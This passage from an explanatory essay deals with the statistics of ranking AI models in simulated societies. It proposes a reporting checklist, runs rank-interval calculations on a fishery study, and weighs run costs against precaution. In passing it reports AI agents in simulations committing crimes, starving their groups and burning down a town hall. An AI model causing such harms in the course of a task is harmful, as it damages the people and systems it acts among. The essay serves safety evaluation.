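The choice of target matters most for AI models. The simplest funnel plot assumes that all units have the same true rate, which is unlikely for models from different developers. With four or five models, one very violent model would also raise the average and make the others look good. A fixed limit on acceptable harm is therefore a better target than the models' average. A margin is also useful, as with rank intervals, because HQIP (2021) warns that with large numbers of patients a statistically significant difference may not matter clinically.

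Evaluators should also rerun a flagged model before publishing. If 20 models all met the target exactly, about one would still trigger an alert by chance. Of the nine English trusts with high death rates, only four also had high rates the year before.

### A short reporting list

A public comparison of models in a simulation should come with the following information:

- The claim being tested, the exact definition of each outcome measure and the indifference margin, all dated before the first counted run.
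- The exact model versions, temperature, reasoning settings, prompts and tools, and the models behind the other agents.
- The planned number of runs, the rule for stopping, and every run that started, including those that crashed.
- One row of data per run, with its scenario, seed, length and outcomes.
- How the evaluator chose the scenarios, and which changes of wording or rules the order survived.
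- An interval for each difference that the text mentions and, if there is a ranking, a simultaneous rank interval for each model.
- The worst run of each model, and how often people who checked an automatic judge agreed with it.
- Who paid for the work, and whether they sell one of the models or a product that the result would promote.

ISED accepts that evaluators may withhold details that could help someone misuse a model. That is a good reason to keep some prompts or logs private, but rarely a reason to withhold a table of crimes per run.

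Rehm's simulated fishery, in which groups of five agents share a fish stock, shows how the list applies to a published comparison. Rehm names the model versions and ran each of the eight models five times per setting. In one setting, Rehm found the complete split between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 described earlier.

Every model's rank interval is 1 to 8, the widest possible, and no results from these runs could have narrowed it. Ordering any pair among eight models requires a one-sided p-value below 0.05 / 56, or 0.0009, but with five yes-or-no outcomes per model, the smallest p-value Fisher's test can give is 1/252, or 0.004. The order also depends on the definition of failure, as the results for Mistral Large 3 showed, and all the runs took place in versions of one fishery.

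The data support this sentence: "In a simulated fishery with plentiful fish and no laws, all five groups of GPT-5.4 Mini agents avoided starvation for 12 rounds and none of the five Claude Haiku 4.5 groups did, but five runs per model are too few to rank the eight models tested." If Rehm had picked these two models in advance, the data would also support the claim that GPT-5.4 Mini groups avoid starvation more often in this setting, but not the claim that GPT-5.4 Mini is safer.

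### Cost, precaution and the need to choose

Many evaluators would say they can't afford so many runs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) estimate in *AI Agents That Matter* that a single run of one coding agent on a benchmark of over 2,000 tasks could cost more than $8,000, and suggest that this may be why error bars are rare. But without repeated runs, a reported score may be too high. When they reran published agents five times, many of the original scores were higher than all five new scores. If an original score came from just another run under the same conditions, it would have a one in six chance of being the highest.

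A small budget is a good reason to make a weaker claim, but researchers can also test fewer models or use shorter runs. Ten runs can reveal a complete split between two models if each gets five, but they can't separate any of ten models if each gets one. Shortening the runs can make room for more of them, and a new run adds more information than extra days in the same town. Shorter runs would miss a collapse that takes two weeks to develop, so the claim would have to state the shorter period.

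Precaution is a better argument for acting on a single run. If an agent burns down a town hall once, the model can do it, and a developer shouldn't wait for 50 repeats before warning users. But this doesn't show that a rival is safer. Suppose an evaluator runs two models once each, and only the first causes a harm. With 95% limits, the first model's harm rate is at least 5% and the second's is at most 95%, so both could easily have the same rate. Showing that the second model's rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without the harm, and no number of runs can show that it is zero. So the warning should name the harm and the conditions in which it occurred, but not claim that the other model is safer.

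It takes few runs to detect a very large difference, but in a new simulation nobody knows whether a gap is large until someone has measured how much results vary between runs. For example, the 683-crime gap between the Claude and Gemini towns in Emergence World would be significant with one run of each if each town's crime counts across runs followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation below about 246. A few repeats of each would show whether those assumptions are plausible.

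Buyers often have to choose a model before the evidence is conclusive. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish evaluations that answer a scientific question from those that inform a purchase, where cost matters directly. A buyer who cares only about average profit in Business Arena's market can sensibly pick Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has about a 60% chance of being the best of the 15 models. No other model has a better chance, and if the choice is wrong, the better model is probably only slightly better. A company that announced "Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best" on the same evidence would have about a 40% chance of being wrong.

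When a safety ranking is uncertain, the top-ranked model may not be the sensible choice. If a rare disaster would do far more harm than a slightly worse average, a buyer may prefer a model with a longer record to one with a better score from three runs. A buyer can also test two or three candidates on the intended task, start with limited permissions and switch later if problems appear. Readers of a public claim can adjust for their own circumstances in this way only if the claim is published with its scenario, number of runs and uncertainty.
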